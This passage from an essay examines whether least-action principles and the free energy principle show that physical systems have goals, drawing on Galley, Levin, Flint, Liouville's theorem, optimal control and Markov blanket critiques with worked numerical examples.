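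Later work extends the method to other kinds of friction. Galley (2012), in *The classical mechanics of non-conservative systems*, notes that the usual least-action principle fixes where a path ends, whereas a system that runs down needs only a starting position and velocity. He therefore replaces each path with a pair of paths, q₁ and q₂, and uses the action

S = ∫ [L(q₁) − L(q₂) + K(q₁, q₂)] dt

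The function K accounts for the friction. The two paths must meet at the end with the same velocity, but the principle does not fix where they meet. Galley varies the paths and then sets them equal, which gives the equation of motion. He derives drag proportional to speed and drag proportional to speed squared in this way, so a variational principle does not need a fixed final position.

*On Chen's Extended Action for κ(R,T) Gravity* (2026) notes that when q₁ and q₂ are close together, Galley's action reduces to an extra variable times the equation of motion, which is Bateman's idea. In *Hamiltonian treatment of non-conservative systems*, Aykroyd, Bourgoin and Le Poncin-Lafitte (2025) extend the approach to almost any classical problem that starts from initial data.

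### Two devices that work for any law

Bateman's idea works because it places almost no demands on the law. Write the law as ẋ = f(x), where x can be a whole list of numbers. Newton's laws fit this form if the list includes velocities as well as positions. Now introduce an extra variable λ for each number in the list, and take the Lagrangian

L = λ · (ẋ − f(x))

Varying λ gives ẋ = f(x) for any f. Varying x gives an equation for λ, which is λ̇ = −f′(x)λ when x is a single number. λ has no effect on x. For a cup of coffee that is x degrees warmer than the room and cools at a rate rx, λ grows at the rate rλ. Struyve remarks in *Scope of the action principle* (2023) that allowing such auxiliary variables "trivializes the problem" of finding a Lagrangian.

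The other device needs no extra variable. The residual ẋ − f(x) is the gap between the velocity a path has and the velocity the law requires. Square it and add it up over time:

R = ∫ |ẋ − f(x)|² dt

R is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the path obeys the law at every moment. Suppose the coffee starts 60 degrees above room temperature and r is 0.1 per minute. Over ten minutes it cools to 22 degrees above, along a curve for which R is zero. If it cooled to the same temperature at a steady rate, R would be about 13, and if it stayed at 60 degrees, R would be 360. The coffee therefore does what the ball only seemed to do, and takes the path with the least possible value of something. (When random noise disturbs a system, the same integral helps to find its most probable path.)

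In this version, if we fix a final temperature that the law does not lead to, the path with the lowest R violates the law. Fixing only the initial temperature avoids this problem. Struyve instead solves it by multiplying the squared residual by e^λ, where λ is again an extra variable. The stationary paths are then exactly those that obey the law, all of them are minima, and λ can vary in any way.

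Both devices work by copying the law into the Lagrangian. We have to know f to write either one down, so they cannot predict anything that f does not. A dot that moves right at 1 m/s minimises ∫(ẋ − 1)² dt, and a dot that moves left at the same speed minimises ∫(ẋ + 1)² dt. We could film a paper bag blowing down a street, call its recorded path r(t), and say that the bag minimises ∫|ẋ − ṙ(t)|² dt, which would make every twist of its path optimal. Utility functions can similarly fit any behaviour. For laws without velocities, such as the rules for switching cells on and off in the Game of Life, we can minimise a count of violations instead of the integral.

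Douglas's system also has an action if we treat its velocities as separate variables. Gitman and Kupriyanov prove that any set of second-order equations has an action when rewritten this way. But their general method for finding the multiplier uses the solutions of the equations, so we must already know how the system moves to use it.

Struyve shows why it is hard to disqualify every action that contains variables with no physical meaning. Physicists accept the usual action for electromagnetism, even though it depends on potentials whose values nobody can observe directly. One could also suppose that λ is real but can never be observed, since it never affects x.

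### Which action would a planet want to minimise?

Even without these devices, one motion can have several Lagrangians. The simplest alternative to L is −L. It turns every minimum of the action into a maximum but leaves the motion the same, as Euler found with Maupertuis's action.

Other alternatives differ more deeply. Suppose a puck slides without friction on a table, and springs pull it towards the centre equally strongly in every direction. Its ordinary Lagrangian is ½m(ẋ² + ẏ²) − ½k(x² + y²). But the Lagrangian

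L = mẋẏ − kxy

gives the same equations of motion, mẍ = −kx and mÿ = −ky. With the ordinary Lagrangian, the puck's path has the least action over any short enough stretch. With the alternative, it never does, however short the stretch. A brief wobble that moves x and y in the same direction raises the action, and one that moves them in opposite directions lowers it. This weakens the suggestion that a mass on a spring at least economises on action over short stretches. Whether the puck economises depends on which Lagrangian we use to describe it.

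Gitman and Kupriyanov consider a charged particle that circles in a magnetic field and is slowed by drag. The particle has many possible Lagrangians, and the simplest they find contains a logarithm and an arctangent of the velocities. None of these Lagrangians approaches the ordinary one as the drag goes to zero. So if the particle's Lagrangian described its goal, the slightest drag would replace that goal with an unrelated one, while barely changing how the particle moves.

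A planet's motion does not show that it wants to minimise its action, because the same orbit maximises or minimises other quantities, including the squared residual, and nothing in the motion singles out one of them as what the planet wants. Physicists have reasons to prefer the ordinary Lagrangian, such as its simplicity and how easily it reveals conserved quantities, but these are reasons to choose a description and would be the same if the planet wanted nothing.

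A better reply comes from quantum mechanics. In the path integral, each path contributes an arrow whose direction depends on the path's action, so two Lagrangians with the same stationary paths can give different probabilities. Experiments could then provide evidence for one over the other. But reversing the sign of the action turns every arrow into its mirror image and leaves the probability of arrival unchanged, so the experiments would not show whether the particle wants less action or more.

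Some systems have essentially only one Lagrangian. Douglas's example ẍ = y², ÿ = x² has the Lagrangian ẋẏ + ⅓x³ + ⅓y³, which is unique apart from constant factors and terms that don't affect the motion. Its kinetic term, ẋẏ, can be positive or negative, so the action is neither a minimum nor a maximum, even over the shortest stretch of motion.

### A dilemma for the argument from least action

Anyone who infers agency from variational principles has to say which principles count. If any Lagrangian is allowed, including one with extra variables or one constructed from the law itself, almost every law has a variational principle. Saying that a system obeys one then means little more than saying that it obeys a law, which implies agency only if we already assume that obeying a law is a way of having a goal.

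Suppose instead that the Lagrangian may contain only the system's own positions and velocities, and the time. Then many laws fail, including some under which plenty happens. Gitman and Kupriyanov credit Douglas with a pair simpler than the one above:

ẍ = −ẏ, ÿ = −y

Here condition 4 forces g_xy to be zero, and condition 3 then forces g_xx to be zero, so the determinant of g is zero and there is no Lagrangian. Yet y oscillates forever, and x oscillates with it, usually while drifting steadily in one direction, so motion doesn't require a least-action principle. If we accept only Lagrangians of the form kinetic minus potential energy, even the damped oscillator doesn't have one.

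A defender could answer that friction is not fundamental. Galley shows that an oscillator linked to a very large number of others can lose energy exactly as if friction were slowing it, although the whole collection conserves energy and has an ordinary action. Perhaps every apparent exception in our universe disappears once we include all the molecules. Least action would then be a substantial fact about our physics, but this would support the universal claim only if having an ordinary action were a sign of agency. It would not support the inevitability claim, which also covers universes whose fundamental laws resemble Douglas's.

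## Is minimising action the same as pursuing a goal?

Michael Levin treats least action as a sign of very faint agency. In Levin Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions*, he writes that even bowling balls have "the tiniest, most basic, nano-goals" because they follow least-action laws. On his account, a system has a goal whenever the tools of goal-based sciences such as cybernetics help an engineer predict and control it, so a bowling ball can have one without thinking about what it wants.

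Levin's example is a roller coaster. The engineer who designs it has to get the train up the hill, but can rely on it to come down by itself. Levin calls following an energy gradient the simplest goal there is, but still "not 0" on the scale of goal-directedness. He also argues from continuity. Every person was once a fertilised egg, so anyone who thinks that people have goals must either accept that a single cell, a small bag of chemicals, has them too, or explain when in a person's development they appeared.

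The physicist Max Tegmark reaches a similar conclusion with a longer argument in *Life 3.0* (2017). He calls behaviour goal-oriented if it is easier to explain by its effect than by its cause, and he notes that physicists can state their laws either as the past causing the future or as nature optimising something. In thermodynamics, entropy, a measure of disorder, tends to rise, and Tegmark describes this as a built-in goal of dissipation. In his account, living things dissipate energy faster by copying themselves, evolution made replication a goal in its own right, and feelings such as hunger arose as rules of thumb that served replication.

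The AI researcher Joscha Bach disagrees about the lowest level of physics. In *Conversation between Joscha Bach, Chris Fields, and Michael Levin*, he suspects that it is "just mechanical" and compares particles to vortices in a bathtub, which last while other patterns disperse, even though the water doesn't favour them. Bach thinks of agency as the control of future states, and he finds it in cells. He does not rule it out in Jupiter's storms, but he would first want a simulation to show a storm departing from energy-optimising behaviour in a way that only memory and a model of the future could explain. So Bach treats following an energy gradient as the behaviour of a system without agency.

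Fields, who works on quantum information and biology, agrees that planning takes some complexity but is less sure that particles lack it. He says that what we call a particle might be complicated at its own scale, which we have no means of observing. This is a reason for caution about particles, but it doesn't support the argument from least action, which relies on the simple motion we can observe.

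### A hill with and without friction

While the roller coaster train rolls without friction, its path has a stationary action. The train ending up at the bottom of the hill is a separate fact, and it can't stay there without friction or brakes.

Suppose the train starts from rest at the top of a 20 m hill and faces another hill of the same height. There is no friction, so its total energy never changes. With g = 10 m/s², it reaches the bottom at 20 m/s, climbs the other hill to 20 m, stops for an instant and rolls back, and it will do this forever. It moves fastest at the bottom, so it spends less time on each metre of track there than anywhere else.

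"Following energy gradients" is a better description of a marble sinking through honey. When drag is that strong, the marble's speed is proportional to the force on it:

ẋ = −V′(x)/(mγ)

Here V is the potential energy and γ is the strength of the friction. The marble always moves towards lower potential energy and stops where the slope is zero. Computers use the same rule, called gradient descent, to search for the minimum of a function. The frictionless train obeys mẍ = −V′(x), so the slope determines its acceleration rather than its velocity, and the train overshoots the point where the slope is zero.

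Levin could reply that, either way, the engineer doesn't have to make the train descend. But engineers also rely on steel to stay rigid and on parked trains to stay parked. If a goal is anything that a system can be left to do by itself, having a goal amounts to obeying a law. Levin's reason for denying that a thermos flask has knowledge also applies to the train, since we can predict its descent just as well from Newton's law as from a goal.

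### How to test for a target

The convergence test has its roots in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which calls behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a final condition in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to an attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

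"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) rejects the view that all machines are purposeful. A clock runs in an orderly way, but not towards any final condition. A gun can serve someone's purpose, but people can also fire it at random. A thrown object is passive, because all the energy in its motion comes from the throw. The paper's example of a machine with a purpose of its own is a torpedo that seeks its target.

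Such a torpedo works by negative feedback, so its remaining error controls what it does next. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that all purposeful behaviour needs some signal from the goal at some time, although a frog's strike at a fly is too quick to correct once it has begun. Feedback can also go wrong, as when a machine chasing a moving light turns too sharply, overshoots, turns back harder and misses altogether. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this to patients with a damaged cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their lips. None of this requires the future to act on the past, so purpose in their sense is compatible with determinism.

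*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) states the test without specifying a mechanism. An optimising system is one that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations, its basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target configurations, and continues to do so when disturbed. For example, a program can find the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the program still arrives at the same answer.

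A satellite fails Flint's test, like the planet struck by an asteroid. Billiard balls fail too, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. A ball in a valley passes, but only because of friction, which Flint doesn't mention here. Without friction, the ball would roll back and forth like the frictionless train. Later he gives a satellite's orbit as an example of a limit cycle, a loop that a system settles into. This seems to be a slip, because a satellite without friction doesn't settle into any particular loop.

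Passing Flint's test doesn't make something an agent, since he counts a tree as an optimising system but not as a goal-directed agent. Another essay, *Defining optimization*, calls simple attractors "boring optimization" because people usually care about optimisation that is surprising or impressive. So convergence is a modest requirement, but a system that only has a stationary action doesn't meet even that.

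### Why frictionless motion cannot converge

Liouville's theorem shows that this failure is general. A pendulum's phase space is a plane with position along one axis and momentum along the other. If we know only roughly how the pendulum starts, its possible starting states fill a small patch of the plane. Each point in the patch moves as the pendulum would from that state. The theorem says that without friction the patch can change shape but not area. For systems with more parts, phase space has more dimensions, and the patch's volume stays the same.

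The proof is short. Call the position q, the momentum p and the total energy H. Frictionless motion obeys Hamilton's equations, which are equivalent to the Euler–Lagrange equation:

q̇ = ∂H/∂p, ṗ = −∂H/∂q

The rate at which a small patch expands, as a fraction of its area, is the rate of stretching along q plus the rate of stretching along p:

∂q̇/∂q + ∂ṗ/∂p = ∂²H/∂q∂p − ∂²H/∂p∂q = 0

Any stretching of a set of states in one direction comes with equal squeezing in the other, so its volume stays the same. A closed system without friction therefore can't funnel a large basin of states into a small target set, and an isolated ball with an ordinary action cannot converge on anything. Levin takes the least-action principle as evidence of a goal, but the best evidence would be this kind of convergence, which the principle rules out for an isolated system.

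Systems that start in different positions can briefly reach the same position while their velocities still differ. For example, three masses on identical springs, each with a 2-second period of oscillation, start from rest 10, 20 and 30 cm from their equilibrium position. After half a second all three are at that position, but they are moving at 0.31, 0.63 and 0.94 m/s, so they separate again.

With friction, the pendulum's small swings obey the same equation as the damped mass on a spring. Friction adds a term −γp to the equation for ṗ. The two stretching rates then add up to −γ instead of zero, and the area shrinks in proportion to exp(−γt). The table shows a pendulum that starts with a 10-degree swing, with and without damping at a rate of 0.5 per second.

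| Time | Swing without friction | Swing with friction | Area left with friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10° | 10° | 100% |
| 2 s | 10° | 6.1° | 37% |
| 5 s | 10° | 2.9° | 8.2% |
| 10 s | 10° | 0.8° | 0.7% |

After 10 seconds the range of positions and the range of velocities have each shrunk to about 8% of their original size, so their product has shrunk to about 0.7%, or exp(−5), of its original value. A push along the way widens the swing permanently if there is no friction, but with friction the extra swing dies away.

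Having an action doesn't determine whether a system converges. The damped pendulum converges, yet it has an action, with a Lagrangian that grows as exp(γt). This is consistent with Liouville's theorem because the momentum that goes with this Lagrangian is exp(γt) times mass times velocity. By the theorem, area measured with this momentum stays constant, while area measured with velocity shrinks.

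The pendulum also shows how something can increase gradually from zero, as goals might despite Levin's argument from continuity. As we reduce the damping rate from 0.5 to 0.05 to 0.005 per second, the pendulum settles more and more slowly, and at exactly zero it never settles.

### Where the disorder goes

A defender of goals in physics could correctly point out that nobody has ever seen a perfectly isolated, frictionless ball, and that real balls do settle in valleys. This is compatible with the universe as a whole obeying Liouville's theorem, because part of a closed system can converge by passing its disorder to the rest.

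Suppose a 1 kg ball rolls down into a valley 1 m deep and comes to rest. Its 10 joules of energy end up as heat in the ground and the air. At 300 kelvin, this raises the entropy of the surroundings by 10/300, or 0.033 joules per kelvin. Dividing by Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, gives 2.4 × 10²¹, so the number of microscopic states available to the surroundings has grown by a factor of about e to the power of 2.4 × 10²¹. Although the ball has far fewer likely states than before, the ball and its surroundings together have far more. If we could track every molecule, we would see that the volume of possible states had not shrunk but had spread out in fine threads through a much larger region of phase space.

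This reply allows for targets in a universe without fundamental friction, but it makes them depend on how a system differs from its surroundings. The ball settles because it is warmer or faster than its surroundings, and they can absorb this usable energy. The least-action principle holds whether or not these conditions are met. A planet far from anything that could slow it down has a stationary action but no target. If agency requires convergence, the planet is a counterexample to the universal claim.

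Tegmark has a stronger case than Levin here because he appeals to dissipation as well as least action. However, Flint concludes that the whole universe is not an optimising system with maximum entropy as its target, or is only an extremely weak one. Nearly all possible configurations of the universe are already close to maximum entropy, so the target would include almost every configuration it could start from, which hardly makes it a target. Shuffling a pack of cards similarly leads to disorder because most orders of the cards are disorderly. Tegmark may well be right that goals arose from dissipation through evolution, but this wouldn't show that dissipation was already a goal.

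### Is a ball like a controller?

Optimal control theory offers a more mathematical way to connect action with goals. Engineers use it to steer rockets and robots at the lowest cost. At each moment a controller chooses an input u, such as the thrust of a motor. The state x then changes at a rate f(x, u), and a cost C(x, u) builds up. Let J(x, t) be the lowest cost still to come, starting from state x at time t. It obeys the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation:

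−∂J/∂t = min over u of [ C(x, u) + f(x, u) ∂J/∂x ]

In words, the best input is the one that best balances the cost now against its effect on the cost later.

Suppose the controller can choose the velocity of a ball directly, so that f(x, u) = u, and suppose that its cost is the ball's Lagrangian, ½mu² − V(x). The expression in brackets is smallest when mu = −∂J/∂x. Substituting this and writing S for −J gives

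∂S/∂t + (1/2m)(∂S/∂x)² + V(x) = 0

This is the Hamilton–Jacobi equation, which physicists use to describe the motion of a ball. The minus sign arises because J counts the action still to come, whereas S in mechanics usually counts the action so far. The equation might seem to make the ball an optimal controller whose cost function is the action.

The ball and a goal-directed controller respond differently to a disturbance. The ball thrown at 10 m/s is at its highest point, 5 m up, after 1 second. Suppose a gust then lifts it another metre without changing its velocity. A controller designed to return it to the hand at 2 seconds with the least action would immediately give it a downward velocity of 1 m/s. The actual ball starts to fall from rest and is still a metre above the hand at 2 seconds. The solution of the control problem is a policy, a rule that gives the best input from any state,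 including states outside the planned path. The ball has no such policy for reaching the hand.

Another difference is that the action may have no minimum, as with the mass on a spring. Over 1.5 seconds, a 10 cm bump in its path lowers the action by 0.021 joule-seconds. The reduction grows with the square of the bump's height, so a 10 m bump would lower the action by about 206 joule-seconds, and larger bumps would lower it without limit. A controller designed to minimise this action would have no best policy, yet the mass moves in an ordinary way.

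In a control problem, the cost is also separate from the dynamics. If an engineer changes the cost from battery charge to flight time, the same drone will fly differently. For the ball, the Lagrangian is both the cost and the law of motion. Doubling the potential energy in it changes the dynamics to those of a ball in stronger gravity, rather than giving the ball a different goal under the same dynamics.

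A drone has alternatives in a sense that a ball does not, even though its circuits obey the laws of physics as strictly as the ball does. The equations for the drone's body leave the thrust open, and another part of the drone determines it from measurements, which no part of the ball does.

An engineer can program a motor to hold an arm in place by pushing back in proportion to the arm's displacement and velocity. The arm then obeys the same equation as a mass on a damped spring, so the convergence test alone does not distinguish them. But changing one number in the motor's memory gives the arm a new target. Flint calls this property retargetability, and remarks that a microscopic change to a ball in a valley will not generally send it somewhere else. The motor also draws on its own energy supply, which makes its behaviour active in Rosenblueth and colleagues' terms.

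Flint warns against expecting every optimising system to divide into a controller and a thing controlled. A tree has no separate controller, yet it grows back after losing a branch. So the lack of a separate controller doesn't by itself show that the ball has no goal. But unlike a tree, the ball also fails to recover from disturbances.

### Going around an obstacle

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James used obstacles to distinguish pursuing a goal from mere attraction. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, they press against the card and never go around it. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing is in his way, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs over it or finds another route. Romeo can change his path to reach a fixed end, whereas the filings' path is fixed and luck determines whether they reach the magnet.

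This requires more than recovery from a push. A ball in a valley returns to the bottom after a knock, but a fence halfway down the slope will stop it permanently. Flint adds a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom. The robot can lift the ball over the fence, so the combined system can recover from more kinds of disturbance than the ball can under gravity alone. He sees a continuous scale of robustness from the ball alone to the ball with the robot.

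In his talk *Nothing in biology makes sense without teleology*, Levin follows James in describing intelligence as reaching the same goal by different means. He says that observation alone can't establish it, so an experimenter has to put barriers in the way. His group scrambled the faces of tadpoles, putting the eyes on the back of the head and the mouth off to one side. The organs moved along unusual routes, sometimes going too far and coming back, and the tadpoles still became largely normal frogs. He also cites older work on newts that have extra copies of their chromosomes and unusually large cells. A cross-section of a kidney tubule normally has about 8 to 10 cells. When the cells are larger, fewer of them form the tubule, and when they are largest, a single cell bends around to form it.

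These are much better evidence of goals than the roller coaster. Levin contrasts them with a process in which genes and local physics run forward to produce something complex. He says "there is no goal" in that process, because the system doesn't represent a set point and correct its distance from it. But everything in that process could obey a least-action principle. In the lab's FAQ, he defines an agent as something that takes measurements, compares them with a set point and tries to reduce the error. A bowling ball does none of this. He could say that a bowling ball has a nano-goal without being an agent. The word "goal" would then cover both cases, but the evidence from tadpoles would no longer support the claim about bowling balls.

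A system needn't be complicated to get around obstacles. In the conversation with Bach and Fields, Levin mentions a very simple system that constantly produces a substance that repels it. If the system enters a dead end in a maze, the substance builds up and drives it out. This example makes it hard to say where James's contrast begins to apply, but the system still relies on a specific mechanism that a ball on a least-action path lacks.

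### Dropping a bird from a tower

In *Biological Extension of the Action Principle*, the astronomer Attila Grandpierre (2008) tries to keep the link between action and goals while distinguishing organisms from particles. He imagines dropping a living bird from the Tower of Pisa. The starting conditions determine where a ball or a dead bird will land, but a living bird can fly back up or away. He proposes that organisms select their end points by a principle of *most* action, and that the least-action principle then determines the path to each one.

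He proposes that organisms maximise their distance from thermodynamic equilibrium, which he calls extropy, added up over a lifetime. Extropy multiplied by a temperature is an energy, so the total over time has the units of action. But this doesn't make it mechanical action, just as torque isn't energy although both have units of newton-metres. The mechanical action of an ordinary body also has no maximum, because adding a fast enough wobble to the body's path always raises it.

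The second step has a similar problem. Least action for a body moving under gravity between two chosen points in a fixed time gives the parabola of a thrown ball, and birds don't fly like that. Grandpierre instead has in mind the path that requires the least effort or time from the bird, and finding that path is a problem in optimal control. Even as a rule about what organisms maximise, his proposal has clear exceptions, such as Pacific salmon, which die after spawning once.

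He bases the bird's freedom on the suggestion that a photon in a living body perceives all the possible paths at once and goes where the organism most needs it. He takes this as a form of elementary consciousness. The path integral doesn't support his suggestion, because it doesn't require particles to perceive or compare paths. The suggestion also blurs his own distinction, because photons are particles.

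His bird is still a good example of what the ball lacks. It stores energy in its muscles, senses that it is falling, and can land on the roof or in a tree. These abilities come from ordinary physiology, not from the laws of motion that the bird shares with the ball.

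## Does the free energy principle show that a bounded system infers its surroundings?

The neuroscientist Karl Friston argues that we can describe almost anything that lasts as if its inside estimated what lies outside it, though nothing in a bowling ball, for example, makes such estimates. In *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics* (2019), he attempts a theory of every "thing" that is statistically distinct from other things, and concludes that we can interpret a thing's internal states as making inferences about the states outside it. If so, everything that persists has something like an internal model, even a planet, which doesn't literally have one.

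The argument starts from random motion and ends with variational free energy, without using mechanical action. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) sets out the steps in general form. Two rooms with a wall between them are enough to illustrate most of them.

### Two rooms and a wall

Let η, b and μ be the temperatures of the room next door, the wall and this room, each in degrees above its usual value. Heat passes between the wall and each room and also leaks away elsewhere, while draughts, sunshine and people add random disturbances. Suppose the temperatures change at these rates per hour:

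dη/dt = −2η + b + noise

db/dt = η − 2b + 0.5μ + noise

dμ/dt = 0.5b − 2μ + noise

The general form is dx/dt = f(x) + ω, where x lists all the states, the flow f(x) is their rate of change without noise, and ω is Gaussian noise with covariance 2Γ. In the rooms example, Γ is 1 for each temperature.

The temperatures never stop fluctuating, but the probability of finding them at given values settles into a fixed pattern, the steady-state density p(x). The pattern stays fixed when the flow brings probability into each region as fast as the noise spreads it out:

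∇·(Γ∇p − fp) = 0

The next step rewrites the flow in terms of the surprisal, I(x) = −ln p(x):

f = −Γ∇I + Q∇I

Q is an antisymmetric matrix, meaning that swapping its rows and columns reverses its sign. When Q is constant, putting the new form of f into the steady-state condition and using p∇I = −∇p leaves ∇·(Q∇p). This is zero because the entries of Q cancel in pairs, so the formula satisfies the condition. If Q varies from state to state, the formula needs a correction term.

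The Γ term points down the slope of the surprisal, towards more probable states, and offsets the spreading caused by noise. The Q term circulates among states of equal surprisal. The descent need not be purposeful. Surprisal is low where the system tends to be, so moving down it means returning to the usual states, as a marble in a bowl does. The descent, like convergence, depends on dissipation. Without noise and friction only the circulation remains, and Hamilton's equations have exactly that form.

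The rooms have no circulation, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Their surprisal is

I = η² + b² + μ² − ηb − 0.5bμ + constant

Its slope in the μ direction is 2μ − 0.5b, and dμ/dt is minus this slope plus noise.

### From a blanket to a belief

No term in this formula combines η with μ. The second derivatives of I form the precision matrix of the distribution, where the missing term appears as a zero:

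| | Next room (η) | Wall (b) | This room (μ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next room (η) | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Wall (b) | −1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| This room (μ) | 0 | −0.5 | 2 |

The zero means that once we know the wall's temperature, this room's temperature tells us nothing more about the room next door. The wall is therefore a Markov blanket:

p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) p(μ | b)

Friston divides a blanket into sensory states, which internal states do not influence, and active states, which external states do not influence. Here, the wall's face towards the next room could be the sensory state, and its face towards this room could be the active state. Using a single temperature for the whole wall gives the same kind of result with less algebra.

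If we know b, we should expect the next room to be at b/2 and this room at b/4. For example, when the wall is 1 degree warmer than usual, the expected temperatures are 0.5 next door and 0.25 here. Whatever b is, the expected temperature next door is twice the expected temperature here.

Such a map requires the inside to vary in enough ways. If the blanket could vary in two independent ways and the inside in only one, different blanket states would have the same expected internal state. Friston and colleagues limit the straightforward use of the principle to things with more internal states, and more active states, than sensory states. The rooms have the map even though they don't meet this condition.

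The map lets the expected internal state stand for a whole probability distribution over external states. In the rooms this distribution, q, is a bell curve centred on 2μ with a variance of 0.5. Friston calls it a belief, and this is where the derivation begins to use the vocabulary of inference. Variational free energy compares the belief with the actual probabilities:

F = I(b, μ) + D[q ‖ p(η | b)]

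D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from the distribution of temperatures next door given the wall. It is never negative, so F is an upper bound on the surprisal of the wall and this room together. In the rooms, if q depends on the present value of μ and we leave out constants,

F = 0.69b² + (μ − b/4)² + 4(μ − b/4)²

The first two terms are the surprisal, and the last is the divergence. The table gives their values when the wall is 1 degree warmer than usual.

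| This room | Centre of the belief about next door | Surprisal | Divergence | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.25° | 0.5° | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.5° | 1° | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1° | 2° | 1.25 | 2.25 | 3.50 |

Free energy is lowest when this room is at 0.25 degrees, where the belief matches what the wall's temperature implies about next door. A room at 1 degree tends to cool towards 0.25, and a room at 0 tends to warm towards it, so the room behaves as if it were correcting an estimate of the temperature next door. In the full theory, active states also change in the direction that lowers free energy, so a thing seems to act in ways that make its sensations less surprising. In the rooms, that action is a warm room warming its side of the wall.

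### Living things and the steady state

The derivation needs a steady state, meaning a fixed list of states whose probabilities do not change. The philosopher Kathryn Nave objects in *A Drive to Survive* (2025) that living things change the states that the derivation treats as fixed. For example, a tadpole has gills and a tail but becomes a frog with lungs and legs, so a list of variables suited to the tadpole does not suit the frog.

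Death is also a problem. Friston and colleagues assume an attractor, a set of states that the system comes to occupy from any starting point. A dead bacterium does not come back to life, so the steady state that the bacterium and its surroundings eventually reach is one in which it is dead.

They can reply that the probabilities need to stay fixed only over the timescale on which the thing exists. This seems reasonable for a bacterium between divisions, and even the rooms have a steady state only while the house stands. The reply works less well for the tadpole, because a shorter timescale leaves out the change we wanted to describe. It also means that the principle assumes persistence rather than explaining it. Friston and colleagues say much the same. They ask what things must do if they exist, whereas the usual question is what things must do in order to exist. A bacterium passes the autonomy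 test by doing the work that keeps it in existence, and the derivation starts by assuming the result of that work.

### Does a barrier guarantee a blanket?

In the rooms, there is neither a direct influence nor a statistical link, because the equation for η does not contain μ and, without circulation, the corresponding slope of the surprisal cannot contain it either. Some researchers working on the principle claimed that a barrier to direct influence always produces a Markov blanket. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2021) proves by counterexample that neither implies the other.

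A heated wall shows how a barrier can fail to be a blanket. Suppose a heating element makes the wall's temperature vary regardless of the rooms, while the wall warms both rooms at a rate set by c:

db/dt = −b + noise

dη/dt = −η + cb + noise

dμ/dt = −μ + cb + noise

Neither room affects the other. But if the next room is warmer than the wall's present temperature would suggest, the wall was probably warmer a while ago, and it will have warmed this room too. So even when we know the wall's present temperature, the two rooms' temperatures have a correlation of c²/(4 + c²). This is 0.2 when c is 1, and 0.0025 when c is 0.1.

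Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2022), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, ask how often blankets occur in linear systems with weak couplings. In their systems, each state returns to its usual value at a rate of 1 and influences the others at much lower rates. A barrier gives a blanket if we ignore the squares of these lower rates, but generally not if we include them. The exceptions are a few special structures and rates that happen to cancel.

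The derivation also requires that circulation not link the outside with the inside, and this condition usually fails even when the squares are ignored. It is most likely to hold when groups of states influence each other equally, as the unheated wall and the rooms do through heat flow. Aguilera and colleagues doubt that organisms are like this. Light from a tree changes the state of an eye, but the eye has no comparable effect on the tree.

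In *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, their reply to Biehl and colleagues, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021) accept that barriers and blankets are independent conditions. They say that the principle applies only to systems with both, and they give a pattern of influences that guarantees both. This preserves the argument, but for fewer systems, because a physical barrier is no longer enough and someone has to check the statistics of each system.

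In *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022), Conor Heins and Lancelot Da Costa address the same problem by working out when a lack of direct influence produces a blanket in systems with bell-shaped steady states. Dalton Sakthivadivel argues in *Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems* (2022) that approximate blankets become more likely as the number of dimensions grows. An approximate blanket may well be good enough in practice, since a correlation of 0.0025 would be hard to detect. But Aguilera and colleagues expect stronger couplings to make the separation worse, as happens in the heated wall.

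Another solution is to use the blanket's whole history. Friston and colleagues showed in 2022 that a barrier makes the paths of internal and external states independent, given their starting points and the complete path of the blanket. This works for the heated wall, because once we know every past temperature of the wall, the only remaining variation in the two rooms comes from separate noise. However, the wall's present state need not record its past, so the wall's history separates the inside from the outside, rather than a physical surface at a given time.

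Biehl and colleagues also question the names of the states. Under one version of the conditions, the states form a chain in which the outside affects the sensory states, which affect the active states, and only the active states affect the inside. The two faces of the wall form such a chain. This makes it doubtful whether the sensory states provide the inside with input. Friston and colleagues answer that simple cells may have this structure, with active filaments beneath a sensitive membrane, and that other versions of the conditions let sensory states affect the inside directly.

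### Is the blanket a real boundary?

Markov blankets come from work on Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how variables depend on one another. Once a modeller knows the variables in a given variable's blanket, the rest are unnecessary for predicting it. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish this modelling tool from the much stronger claim that a blanket is a real boundary between an organism and the world.

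The distinction matters for the heated wall, which is a blanket only if we list its past temperatures as well as its present ones. The wall is the same either way, so whether the rooms have a blanket depends on what we choose to list. A blanket also doesn't have to run along the edge of anything. Aguilera and colleagues mention one between the visual cortex and an object that someone is looking at, which could consist of activity in the retina and the position of the eyes.

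Friston finds blankets at every scale, from planets to brains to cells, and treats no scale as privileged, so the number of possible blankets would not trouble him. The statistical independence is a real fact about the chosen variables, but a person still has to choose them, and the autonomy test requires the system itself to mark off what belongs to it. Vicente Raja and colleagues complain in *The Markov Blanket Trick* (2021) that the formalism is a way of extending Bayesian inference to every domain. That seems right if a blanket around any convenient set of variables is enough to start talking about beliefs.

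### Expected and actual temperatures

Even with a perfect blanket, the map connects only expected temperatures. The table compares several ways of guessing the temperature next door for the first pair of rooms, with errors averaged over the steady state.

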